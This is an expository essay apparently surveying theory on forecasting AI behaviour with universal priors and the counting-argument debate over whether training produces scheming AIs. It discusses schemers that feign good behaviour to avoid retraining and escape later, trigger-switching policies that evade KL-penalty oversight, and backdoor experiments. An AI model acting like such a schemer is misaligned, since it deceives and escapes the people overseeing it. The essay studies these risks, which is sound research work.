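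A small example shows why the second condition matters. Every morning, an agent can go right for a reward of 0.4 or go left to a box, where it gets a reward of 1 if it opens the box and nothing if it walks away. The agent discounts the next day's rewards almost to zero. Suppose it gives a weight of 3/4 to policies that would walk away from the box and 1/4 to policies that would open it. It then expects a reward of only 0.25 from going left, so it goes right. The agent would open the box if it reached it, because opening is clearly the best action at that point. But it never goes left, so it never corrects its belief that it would probably walk away.

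Catt and colleagues conjecture that their condition holds except in exotic cases. Kim and Lee call the assumptions unjustified and replace them with a small, constant probability of acting at random. In the example, the agent eventually moves left at random and opens the box, and the weight shifts to policies that open boxes. They prove that, with this change, Self-AIXI's shortfall eventually stays below a small number that depends on the rate of random actions. However, the agent never stops taking random actions, which is a drawback in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

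Self-AIXI also has some practical support. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in two.

The important limitation for forecasting is that Self-AIXI models itself separately from the world, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. If the world contained an exact copy of the agent, learning about its own policy would not change the agent's forecast of the copy. It would have to learn the copy's behaviour from scratch, as AIXI learns about a chess opponent.

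Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, predict from this model that real agents will seek power. They write the agent's "empowerment" as the sum of two terms. One grows as the policy mixture approaches the optimal policy, and the other measures how much control the agent's actions give it over the future. They show that learning maximises the first term and conclude that the agent maximises empowerment. But an agent can match the optimal policy perfectly in a world where that policy gives up control, so maximising the first term doesn't imply maximising empowerment.

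### An imitator that asks for help

Self-AIXI can observe every action of the agent it predicts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider the harder task of replacing someone else, the demonstrator. The imitator starts with a prior over the demonstrator's possible policies, for example one that gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^-n, and updates it only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it does the following:

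1. It ranks the policies by their current weight. It takes a policy seriously if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number set in advance.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these serious candidates gives to the action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act.

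Suppose α is 0.05 and there are three candidates.

| Candidate | Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Z | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The imitator, acting alone | | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The imitator's probabilities for A and B add up to 0.6, so it asks for help with probability 0.4. An ordinary mixture would never ask, and would choose B with probability 0.17. If further evidence makes Z's weight negligible, the imitator chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.1.

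The theorems assume that the demonstrator's policy is in the class. If it has prior weight w, the probability that it always remains among the serious candidates is at least 1 − α/w. In that case, the imitator never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The imitator's requests for help also die away, because

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where θ is the probability of asking at each step, the sum runs over all steps, and |A| is the number of actions. A further theorem covers whole sequences of events: anything sufficiently unlikely to happen with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. This requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

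Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. There are 3^12 = 531,441 candidate policies, and a client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients request a recommendation on three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of requests.

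The theorem guarantees far less than this. With 17 actions, α = 10^-14 and equal weights on all the candidates, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10^50, although the sum it bounds can't exceed the number of steps. The theorem about unlikely events is just as loose here. Even for a single step, it rules out the imitator being certain to cause an event only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below roughly 10^(-2.6 × 10^16).

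The bounds are loose because they grow with 1/w, while the bound on an ordinary mixture's log loss grows with log(1/w). Cohen and colleagues describe the dependence on 1/w as effectively quartic, since α has to be smaller than w. For a demonstrator whose program has 100 bits, the mixture's bound is 100 bits, while 1/w⁴ is 2^400. The researchers acknowledge this weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. The programmers also have to choose α without knowing w, and the paper gives no general method for doing so.

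### Treating one's own actions as choices

An agent that uses a mixture to decide how to act can mislead itself by treating its own random choices as evidence about which action is right. Suppose two programs make identical predictions about how the world responds, but one chooses A with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An agent that gives them equal weight and acts on the mixture chooses A half the time. If it happens to choose A and counts this as evidence, the odds between the programs become nine to one in favor of the first, and its probability of choosing A again rises to 0.82.

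Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, avoids this with a rule that actions are choices, not evidence. His agent has a universal prior over programs that generate the whole record, both actions and observations. The weight of program p after t steps is

w(p | h) ∝ w(p) · Π(k ≤ t) p(oₖ | earlier steps, aₖ),

which multiplies the prior weight by the probabilities that p gave to the observations and leaves out those it gave to the agent's actions. The agent then picks its next action by sampling from the actions that the programs recommend, in proportion to these weights. In the example above, the odds stay at one to one whatever the agent does.

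Self-AIXI updates its mixture over policies on its own actions. It chooses those actions by comparing expected rewards rather than drawing them from the mixture, so they can show that the mixture was predicting the wrong agent. Someone forecasting another party's AI should also treat its actions as evidence, because they don't come from the forecaster's mixture either.

Under Ortega's rule, the agent can't learn what to do from its own behaviour, so it has to learn from demonstrations. Ortega therefore uses a coin flip to decide whether the world or the agent fills certain gaps in the record. If the world fills a gap, the agent observes the answer. If the agent has to fill it, the target is whatever the world would have put there. The agent can't tell in advance which will happen, so it has to make the same prediction in both cases.

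His main theorem bounds the agent's total expected divergence from these targets:

Σ(t) E[Dₜ] ≤ r · (−ln w),

where Dₜ measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the target's at step t, w is the prior weight of the program that generates the world's part of the record, and r is the largest odds that the agent, and not the world, has to fill a gap. If the correct action is always certain, the same number bounds the expected number of mistakes. For a world program of 1,000 bits and a fair coin, the agent makes at most 693 mistakes on average, ever. If the agent has to fill nine gaps in ten, the bound is nine times as large, or about 6,200.

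This rate is much better than the asking imitator's because it grows with the program's length rather than exponentially in it. But the program has to generate all of the world's output, including the observations, while Cohen and colleagues need only the demonstrator's policy. The result also depends heavily on the coin flip. If the agent can tell whether it is about to see an answer or has to give one, a program can predict every demonstration perfectly and still recommend something else on the agent's turn. Ortega excludes this case by assumption and says that his results are not safety guarantees.

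### What past behaviour cannot reveal

The same problem affects any forecast based on past behaviour. If a program P fits everything an AI has done so far, a second program can run P until step t and then do something else. The second program has to contain P and descriptions of t and the new behaviour. If t takes 20 bits, enough for any number up to about a million, and the new behaviour takes another 20, the second program is 40 bits longer than P. The universal prior therefore makes it 2^-40, or about 10^-12, times as likely as P.

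No action before step t can change these odds, because both programs give it the same probability and Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number. After a hundred thousand steps, the odds are still one in a trillion, and they still come entirely from the prior. If the AI does switch, a forecaster who has only these two hypotheses loses 40 bits on that step, which is exactly what the loss bound permits.

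One in a trillion is the weight of a single program with one switching time. There are about a million such programs, one for each possible t, and together they have odds of about 2^-20, or one in a million. After half a million uneventful steps, half of them are ruled out and the rest are as likely as before, relative to P. Some switches also take far fewer bits to describe. A program that already computes which action is best can switch to the worst with a few extra bits, and the trigger can be an event instead of a fixed time, such as the first time the AI has access to a bank account. A switch that adds ten bits has odds of about one in a thousand.

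AIs don't come from coin flips, so the actual chance of a switch depends on whether training tends to produce policies that switch, which can't be determined from the lengths of the programs. A developer can get better evidence by creating the trigger artificially and observing the AI, because the two programs behave differently when the trigger is present.

The asking imitator applies the same remedy automatically. If α is 10^-14, it still considers a switching program with odds of 10^-12. If P and the switching program are each certain of a different action at step t, every action's lowest probability across the two programs is zero, so the imitator asks the demonstrator. But there is a different switching program for each of the first million steps, so it asks a million times in a row, and each answer eliminates one program. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar worst case, in which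 a different policy disagrees with the truth at each step and the imitator learns very slowly. Their huge bounds have to cover such cases.

### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often penalise it for departing from a base model that imitates human text. They hope the trained model will collect more reward without doing anything a person wouldn't do. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that this penalty can fail for an advanced agent even if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

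The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for its actions to the base model's. If the base model matched the person exactly, it would assign probability zero to any action the person would never take, and the penalty for taking that action would be infinite. But a Bayesian imitator is uncertain about what the person would never do, because it assigns some weight to every policy in its class that fits the record, including policies that later switch to different behavior.

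Suppose an agent copies the imitator until step t and then follows the switching program from the example above. The imitator gave that program a weight of about 2^-40, so the total penalty is at most about 40 bits. Nearly all of it falls on the first few steps after the switch. Only the switching program predicted those actions, so the imitator then assigns high probability to the program's later actions, and the agent can continue with almost no further penalty. Over a million steps, the average penalty is at most about 0.00004 bits per step.

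The penalty can be even smaller in a new kind of situation. The imitator has no data about what the person would do there, so it gives more weight to simple policies, including bad ones. An agent that collects reward for bad behaviour therefore has a reason to create such situations. The 2024 paper proves a version of this for a universal prior. It also reports evidence, from fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning, that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although it describes the systems of the time as too weak to show the exact failure.

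They propose instead measuring the divergence from an imitator that asks for help. As long as the person's true policy is among the serious candidates, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action is at most the person's own. An action the person would never take therefore gets probability zero, and the penalty for it is infinite again. This restores the guarantee in theory, but such an imitator may need to ask for help many times.

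### The loss bound for a trillion-parameter model

The examples so far use policies that take at most a few hundred bits to describe. A neural network with a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. The code that runs it adds a negligible amount. If this is the shortest description of the network's policy, the universal prior gives the policy a weight of about 2^(−1.6 × 10^13). A forecaster who uses the prior may then lose up to 1.6 × 10^13 bits more than one who knows the network.

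Suppose the network writes text by choosing from 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). A forecaster that treats every token as equally likely loses 16 bits per token. It could therefore continue this way for a trillion tokens, one for each parameter, without exceeding the bound. At a hundred tokens per second, this would take more than three hundred years. A universal mixture would learn much faster, because simple hypotheses about grammar and common knowledge would soon predict most of the text. But these hypotheses only approximate the network, and the theorem doesn't establish how well they predict the rare decisions that matter for safety.

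Shorter descriptions may exist. The bound on the mixture's loss applies to every hypothesis it contains, so a rougher copy of the network can stand in for the original if it predicts almost as well. Rounding each parameter to four bits reduces the bound to 4 × 10^12 bits, plus any added prediction loss from the rounding.

Describing how developers made the network is more promising. A program that contains the training code, the training data and the random seed can produce the parameters by rerunning the training. Including the data makes the program shorter than the parameters only if the data are small. Ten trillion tokens that compress to three bits each would take 3 × 10^13 bits, nearly twice as many as the parameters. But if a forecaster already has the data, the program needs only the code, the seed and a record of any hardware randomness. If these fit into ten megabytes, the bound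 falls to 8 × 10^7 bits, about 200,000 times lower than the bound from listing the parameters.

Eighty million bits is still a lot of surprise, and the person who has the data and the code is usually the developer. Developers don't need a prior to find out what their network does in a given situation, because they can run it. The universal prior would be most useful to outsiders, but the larger bound applies to them.

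### Measuring agency against the prior

A prior over policies has another use besides forecasting, which is to say how much of an agent something is. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposes to ask how rarely a policy picked at random from a simplicity prior would do as well. For a policy π and a goal U, the measure is

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[E(U | π′) ≥ E(U | π)],

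where π′ is the random policy and E(U | π) is how well π achieves the goal on average. Suppose the goal is to open a lock with a random 20-bit code in one attempt. About one policy in 2^20 succeeds, whether by luck or because the code is in its program, so a policy that opens the lock scores about 20 bits. If half of all policies achieve a goal, achieving it is worth only one bit.

The better-known measure is *Legg–Hutter intelligence*, named after Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. It has no separate goal, and averages a policy's reward over all environments:

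Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where w(ν) is the weight of environment ν and V(π, ν) is the policy's expected reward there, between 0 and 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and Catt and colleagues show that Self-AIXI's score approaches it. But skill in any one complex environment hardly counts. If the world with the lock has a weight of 2^-30, opening the lock adds at most a billionth to Υ. Legg–Hutter intelligence also depends heavily on the choice of universal mixture, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows, and Kosoy's measure needs a reference machine too.

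Kosoy's measure is more useful for someone who doesn't know an agent's goal, because the same policy can be tested against many goals. A high g isn't enough by itself, since every policy is perfect at the goal of doing exactly what it does. Kosoy therefore counts a policy as an agent with goal U if g is much larger than the length of the shortest description of U. This rules out a goal that just copies an n-bit policy, because the goal takes about n bits to describe and the policy's g can't exceed n.

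In chess, this means that an excellent program that took years to develop gets no more credit than a short one that searches every continuation to the end of the game and would need longer than the age of the universe to make a move. Suppose the rules and the aim of winning take 1,000 bits to describe, and the search program takes 1,500. The prior then gives perfect play a probability of at least 2^-1500, so no player can score more than 1,500 bits, or 500 more than the length of the goal's description. A prior that penalised slow programs would distinguish the search program from the one that took years to develop.

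Calculating g also requires the whole policy, because E(U | π) depends on what the agent would do in every situation that might arise, but an observer has only the record of what the agent has done. If P scores highly for a harmless goal, a program that copies P until step t and then pursues a different goal produces the same record up to that step, and the observer again has only the prior to choose between them.

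## Counting programs to predict an AI's goals

No one can tell from an AI's record whether it will later turn to a different goal, so some AI safety researchers try to predict its goals by counting possibilities. They reason that if most of the possible AIs that do well in training have harmful goals, training will probably produce one of those. Critics reply that the same reasoning leads to absurd predictions about existing neural networks, and much of the dispute is about what to count.

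### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He calls such an AI a schemer. For instance, an AI that wanted to make paperclips might do its assigned work well so that its developers wouldn't retrain it to want something else. Once it could escape their control, it would start making paperclips.

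Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each training task. Carlsmith describes three kinds of AI besides schemers that would earn a high reward. One wants to collect gold coins during the task. Another wants something that nearly always coincides with that, such as collecting round gold objects. A third wants the reward itself. Each of these needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a schemer might want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, and would collect the coins as a means to any of these. Schemers therefore outnumber the other kinds among the possible AIs that earn a high reward, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

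Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument. It assumes that scheming would work. If training changes a schemer's goals no matter how well the schemer performs, the AI that wants paperclips has less reason to collect coins.

He doubts the strict argument because it treats training as a random draw from the possible AIs. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance, and this might favour one whole class of AIs over another. He compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner. Bob's city may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if he prefers Mexican food, he probably went to a Mexican restaurant. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might do better to spread probability over cuisines than over restaurants.

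Selection can also overcome very long odds. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, yet engineers build cars. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemers' goals for every other goal that earns a high reward, a ratio he made up. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of goals remaining, a hundred extra steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and he understands that a large training run may have more than a million. But this works only if training can act on some difference between the two classes. If schemers and non-schemers earn the same reward on every task, and nothing else in training favors either class, even a million steps wouldn't change the ratio. Carlsmith expects a difference, because a schemer has to use computation to work out that it should behave well and to watch for a chance to stop.

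Carlsmith gives most weight to the *hazy* version of the counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for an AI to end up as a schemer, so without a good reason to think that training avoids schemers, the possibility deserves substantial probability. He admits that this reasoning is unprincipled, but the number of goals still matters to him. He would not give similar weight to the possibility of an AI that behaves well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since so few goals fit that description. He also wonders whether he takes scheming seriously partly because the people around him do.

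He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed AI that is somewhat more capable than a human, understands its own situation, and is trained with standard methods. This estimate also draws on arguments about the path that training takes, although he thinks most of those arguments also rely on the variety of goals a schemer could have.

### Hubinger's three classes

Carlsmith cites the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as an earlier source of the argument. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger named three classes of well-behaved AI after religious figures. An AI like Christ has the goals its developers want it to have. An AI like Martin Luther, who took the Bible as his authority, tries to follow an outside description of those goals. An AI like Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God was a good bet, behaves well because doing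 so serves some other goal.

Hubinger counted essentially one Christ, because only one set of goals is exactly right. There are more Luthers, because they can refer to the description in different ways, and even more Pascals, because they can have almost any long-term goal. He used these counts as a first estimate of simplicity, reasoning that a member of a larger class is easier to find.

### Why don't all networks overfit?

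Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to whether trained networks overfit, a question with a known answer. A network *overfits* if it does well on its training data and badly on new data. To do well on new data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on that data. More of the possible networks therefore overfit, so by this reasoning, other things being equal, training should produce one that does.

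Belrose and Pope count the possible functions for a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum, correct or not, to every pair, or about 10^430,100,828. If the network trains on 992 problems, roughly 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all 992 right. The share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but it is somewhere around 10^-185,000,000. Real networks trained on this task nevertheless generalise to new problems. Wider networks usually generalise better, even though they can compute more functions, which counting functions would suggest makes them overfit more.

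Belrose and Pope rule out one possible explanation, that networks can't compute the bad functions. They cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on data outside the training set. The networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Some had parameters close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5%.

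Belrose and Pope object to the principle of indifference because the probabilities it assigns depend on how someone divides the possibilities. If we assigned equal probability to every angle at which a die could come to rest, instead of to its six faces, we would overestimate how often it balances on a corner. Dice land on each face equally often because manufacturers design them to. Belrose and Pope see no comparable reason to expect training to produce each goal equally often.

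The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others, which might rescue the counting argument. If an AI has a separate "goal slot" whose contents explain everything it does, then counting goals could be legitimate even though counting input–output functions is not. Belrose and Pope reply that networks trained as a whole generally work better than those assembled from separate modules. In their view, a goal is just a convenient summary of an AI's behaviour.

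They add that even an explicit internal objective may not be what the system pursues. In their example, a hospital's language model proposes many plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect the system to find one that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever, but not to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. Carlsmith replies in a comment on their post that people do act on explicit goals. Someone who buys a flight to New York usually does so because they want to go there, and AIs that plan in this way would have goals in a fairly strong sense.

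Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting example can't support such a low number alone, because refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They also rely on claims about what training favours. For example, networks tend to learn functions in which small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

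Carlsmith thinks this second kind of evidence matters much more than the philosophy of indifference. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and Bob went golfing last week. This shows that he likes golf, but not much about where he eats. Likewise, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against schemers only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming. A preference for simple functions could explain why networks generalise well, in which case we would need to know whether schemers are simpler. Carlsmith also asks what should replace indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and there are no clues, most people would give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer.

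### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope were wrong to give every function the same weight in their calculation. He would instead give the same weight to every string of program code. Many strings can compute the same function, and more strings compute a function that has a short program, because the bits after the end of the program can take any value.

Suppose every string has 200 bits, and the machine ignores whatever follows the end of the program. One simple rule fits the training data and needs 20 bits. There are also 2^50 memorisers of 100 bits each, which store the training data and give different answers everywhere else.

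| | Number of functions | Bits needed | Strings per function | Strings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 1 | 20 | 2^180 | 2^180 |
| Memorisers | 2^50 | 100 | 2^100 | 2^150 |

Counting functions favours a memoriser by about 10^15 to one, whereas counting strings favours the simple rule by 2^30 (about a billion) to one. When counting strings, the odds would be even only if there were 2^80 memorisers. Counting strings is therefore compatible with how networks generalise, and Hubinger considers this generalisation the main reason to worry about schemers. He argues that if training favours simple patterns that account for a lot of data, it might also favour a simple long-term goal that motivates good behaviour on every task.

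A comment under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), a post on the same dispute, adds that Hubinger and others never meant to count functions. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that Belrose and Pope had correctly refuted a mediocre but often used version of the argument. Hubinger's talk is easy to read as making that version. One critic pointed out that counting settings of a network's parameters gives a vast number of Christs, not just one. Hubinger answered that he had been explaining the argument at a very high level.

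### The same calculation for schemers

Hubinger then divides an AI's program into a model of the world, a planning procedure and a goal, and assumes that the first two take the same number of bits in schemers and non-schemers. Say that they take 100 bits of the 200, which leaves 100 for the goal. The intended goal needs *a* bits. A schemer needs *l* bits that make it pursue some long-term goal and *b* more bits to specify which one. If every setting of those *b* bits gives a usable goal, there are 2^b possible schemers, each of which fills 2^(100 − l − b) strings. Together they fill

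2^b × 2^(100 − l − b) = 2^(100 − l) strings.

The number of goals cancels out. The intended goal fills 2^(100 − a) strings, so schemers are more likely if *l* is smaller than *a*, even if every individual schemer has a longer program than the AI with the intended goal. Hubinger thinks that *l* is smaller, and that even the simplest schemer's complete program is probably shorter than that AI's. But nobody has measured any of these lengths, and it is easy to invent numbers to support either conclusion.

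| | Lengths that favour schemers | Lengths that favour the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal (*a*) | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| What every schemer needs (*l*) | 10 bits | 45 bits |
| Choice of long-term goal (*b*) | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Strings with the intended goal | 2^70 | 2^70 |
| Strings with a schemer | 2^90 | 2^55 |
| Odds | about 1,000,000 to 1 for schemers | about 33,000 to 1 for the intended goal |

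The 45 bits in the last column include 35 for working out that good behaviour serves the long-term goal and for recognising a chance to escape. Hubinger adds no such bits because he assumes the shared planning procedure already does both. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, defends this assumption for powerful AIs, since an AI that couldn't plan or deceive effectively wouldn't be powerful. It is harder to defend for weaker systems.

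One commenter objected that Hubinger allows only one goal for non-schemers, although many goals might be close enough to the reward to do equally well. If about a thousand other 30-bit goals earned full reward without scheming, the odds for schemers in the first column would fall from a million to one to about a thousand to one. Hubinger agreed that more realistic assumptions would complicate the model. (Some of those thousand goals might still be harmful, as an AI can have bad goals without being a schemer.)

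Carlsmith accepts that schemers may have simpler goals but thinks this matters little. He argues that any AI that understands its training already has a concept of the intended goal, so the only extra information it needs is a pointer to that concept. If the AI has 2^50 concepts, an efficient pointer takes about 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters in a network of a trillion. In Hubinger's calculation, however, 50 extra bits make a goal 2^50, or about 10^15, times less likely.

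The two results differ because Carlsmith and Hubinger give different reasons why simplicity matters. In Hubinger's model, each extra bit halves the number of strings. For Carlsmith, a simple goal helps mainly by freeing parameters that the network can use to get more reward, and freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion would add almost no reward. He expects a schemer's extra reasoning to use more resources than its simpler goal saves. He estimates that the reasoning would take roughly 0.1% of the network's computation, while the simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He describes this as a toy calculation, but it shows that the same 50 bits can be decisive or trivial depending on how training works.

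### Is this still a count?

One of the post's two authors replied that Hubinger's prior isn't indifferent, because it strongly favours short programs, and that favouring them is a substantive assumption about what is likely. Hubinger responded with the coin-flip derivation of the universal prior, in which the indifference is between 0 and 1 for each bit of a program.

Both descriptions fit the 200-bit example. Every string has the same probability, and the simple rule is 2^80 times as likely as any single memoriser. The disagreement is about why strings, rather than functions, should get equal weight. Hubinger can point out that equal weights on functions wrongly predict overfitting. This is a good reason to prefer some kind of simplicity, but it doesn't show that each extra bit halves a program's probability, or which programming language to measure the bits in.

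The same author saw no reason to expect an argument about Turing machines to apply to neural networks. The author might agree that scheming was a danger if training sampled from Solomonoff's prior, but took this as a reason not to model training that way. In the author's view, a better calculation would start from the distribution that developers use to set a network's initial parameters. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings, but that researchers don't understand them well enough. He also said his formal model wasn't strong evidence for scheming, and that its value was in preventing mistakes in reasoning.

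As evidence, he cited experiments in which he and his colleagues had trained language models to misbehave in response to a trigger. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Critics replied that the researchers had trained the deception in deliberately. The experiments suggest that scheming could be hard to remove once it exists, but they provide little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce it.

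In a later review of Belrose and Pope's post, the writer Zack Davis asked what counting adds if simplicity determines the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, someone who guesses that its bias is 0.6 can be confident of being close, even though almost every possible guess is wrong. Byrnes replied that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". The phrase "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops after "is", its goal becomes whatever is next in the computer's memory.

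The cancellation of *b* supports Davis's point that the number of goals does not by itself make schemers more likely. But the variety of goals still matters, because *l* can be small only if most of the ways to fill in the remaining bits produce a schemer. If only one in 2^20 did, 2^20 times fewer strings would produce schemers, and their million-to-one advantage in the first column would disappear.

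Byrnes's comment led Davis to cut his score for the post from 9 to 1. Davis said he had assumed that training favours fast programs as well as short ones. Byrnes agreed that speed counts against schemers, because they have to keep track of both the truth and their cover story, but he thought the effect might be tiny.

### The AI that paints a barn

Yudkowsky and Soares make a broader claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and on its website. They argue on the website that an AI would pursue something other than the goal its developers trained it towards because there are many ways to perform well in training. Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, and most likely a mixture of many such things. All of these preferences could make it paint the barn, but they could lead it to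 do very different things once it became much smarter.

This can happen without the AI scheming. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to human evolution, which favoured people who had many children but didn't make most people want as many as possible. Sperm and egg banks could give donors hundreds of offspring, yet there are no long queues to donate. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they expect a superintelligent AI to pursue something that humans would find weird and pointless, with human extinction as a side effect.

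Davis objects that if counting programs were the right way to think about neural networks, it would be hard to explain why they work so well. For example, AI assistants can follow instructions in other languages even if developers gave them examples only in English. He also cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to the coin. This is the kind of error that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but moving the coin in about 2% of the training episodes was enough to fix it. The agent didn't learn any of the astronomically many other rules that would also have fitted those episodes.

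Another commenter answered that the unwanted possibilities still far outweigh the wanted ones even when weighted by what networks tend to learn, though he didn't calculate this. Byrnes pointed out that the game-playing agent was far too simple to scheme. Moving the coin works because an agent that wants to go right then behaves differently from one that wants the coin. A schemer would go to the coin wherever the developers put it, so moving the coin wouldn't remove the schemer.

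Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that AIs behave well in situations similar to their training. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they discuss evidence that language models trained to behave well in one respect may also behave well in others. They consider this good news about weak AIs, but they doubt that such a model's representation of "goodness" is close enough to real goodness for a superintelligence to pursue it safely. This objection doesn't depend on how many motives fit the training data, because even a single motive could be dangerous if it were slightly wrong and the AI were powerful enough.

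### Random draws and real training

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares counting goals to Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "random" means. It is 1/3 if we pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Likewise, the post argues, nobody can say what goals a "random" AI would have without saying how to pick one. The post still holds, contrary to Belrose and Pope, that counting arguments provide some evidence.

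A commenter replied that almost any method of sampling goals would rarely produce friendly ones. If AIXI's goal were chosen by picking random bit strings, with more weight on shorter ones, the commenter would bet at odds of 999,999 to one that the goal wouldn't be to build anime cat-girls. The author answered that there is no uniquely correct way to encode goals as strings, and that selection can make a rare property common. The author expects that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs.

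The commenter agreed that training makes a large difference and illustrated this with made-up figures. A superintelligent network with random parameters might have a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Initial training might raise this to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. On these figures, the forecast depends almost entirely on training, and the count of possible goals supplies only the starting point.

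## Whether trained neural networks favour short programs

Developers train an AI instead of drawing it from a list of programs, so the universal prior describes advanced AIs only if training picks policies in roughly the proportions that the prior gives them. For that to happen, random settings of a network's parameters would have to produce simple policies more often than complex ones, with each extra bit of program length halving a policy's probability. Training would then have to work like Bayes' rule, discarding the policies that fail on the training data and leaving the relative odds of the others unchanged. Both conditions would have to hold for very large networks, including in situations that the training data don't cover.

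In small networks, the evidence for the first two conditions is better than the critics of counting arguments might expect. There is much less evidence for the last.

### Why random inputs often give simple outputs

A universal machine that runs random bits prints simple strings far more often than complex ones. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, asked whether ordinary systems do the same. They studied *maps*, rules that turn each input into an output, such as the rule that takes a sequence of RNA letters to the shape the molecule folds into. None of their maps is a universal machine, and each always gives an output.

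Their argument begins with someone who knows the map and runs it on every possible input. This person can list all the outputs with their probabilities, then use a standard code that gives likely outputs short names. An output with probability P gets a name of about 1 − log₂ P bits, so an output that turns up once in a thousand tries needs about 11 bits. The name and the map together are enough to recover the output. Therefore

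K(x | f, n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + constant,

where K(x | f, n) is the length of the shortest program for output x when the map f and the number of inputs n come free. A probable output must have a short description, so a complex output can't be probable.

To get a usable prediction from this, Dingle and colleagues add several assumptions. If the map itself is simple, knowing it hardly helps to describe an output, and x's ordinary Kolmogorov complexity can replace K(x | f, n). The map must also be nonlinear, with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. Since nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, they replace it with a measure K̃ based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard method for shrinking files. They arrive at

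P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the map. They present this as an educated guess about many real systems, not as a theorem.

The Lempel–Ziv method cuts a string into "words", each a pattern that has not occurred before. K̃ is the average number of words from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ of the string's length. For strings of 128 bits, each word adds 7 to K̃. A string of 128 zeros has the minimum K̃ of 7, and changing a zero in the middle to a one raises K̃ to 21, because the string then has three words.

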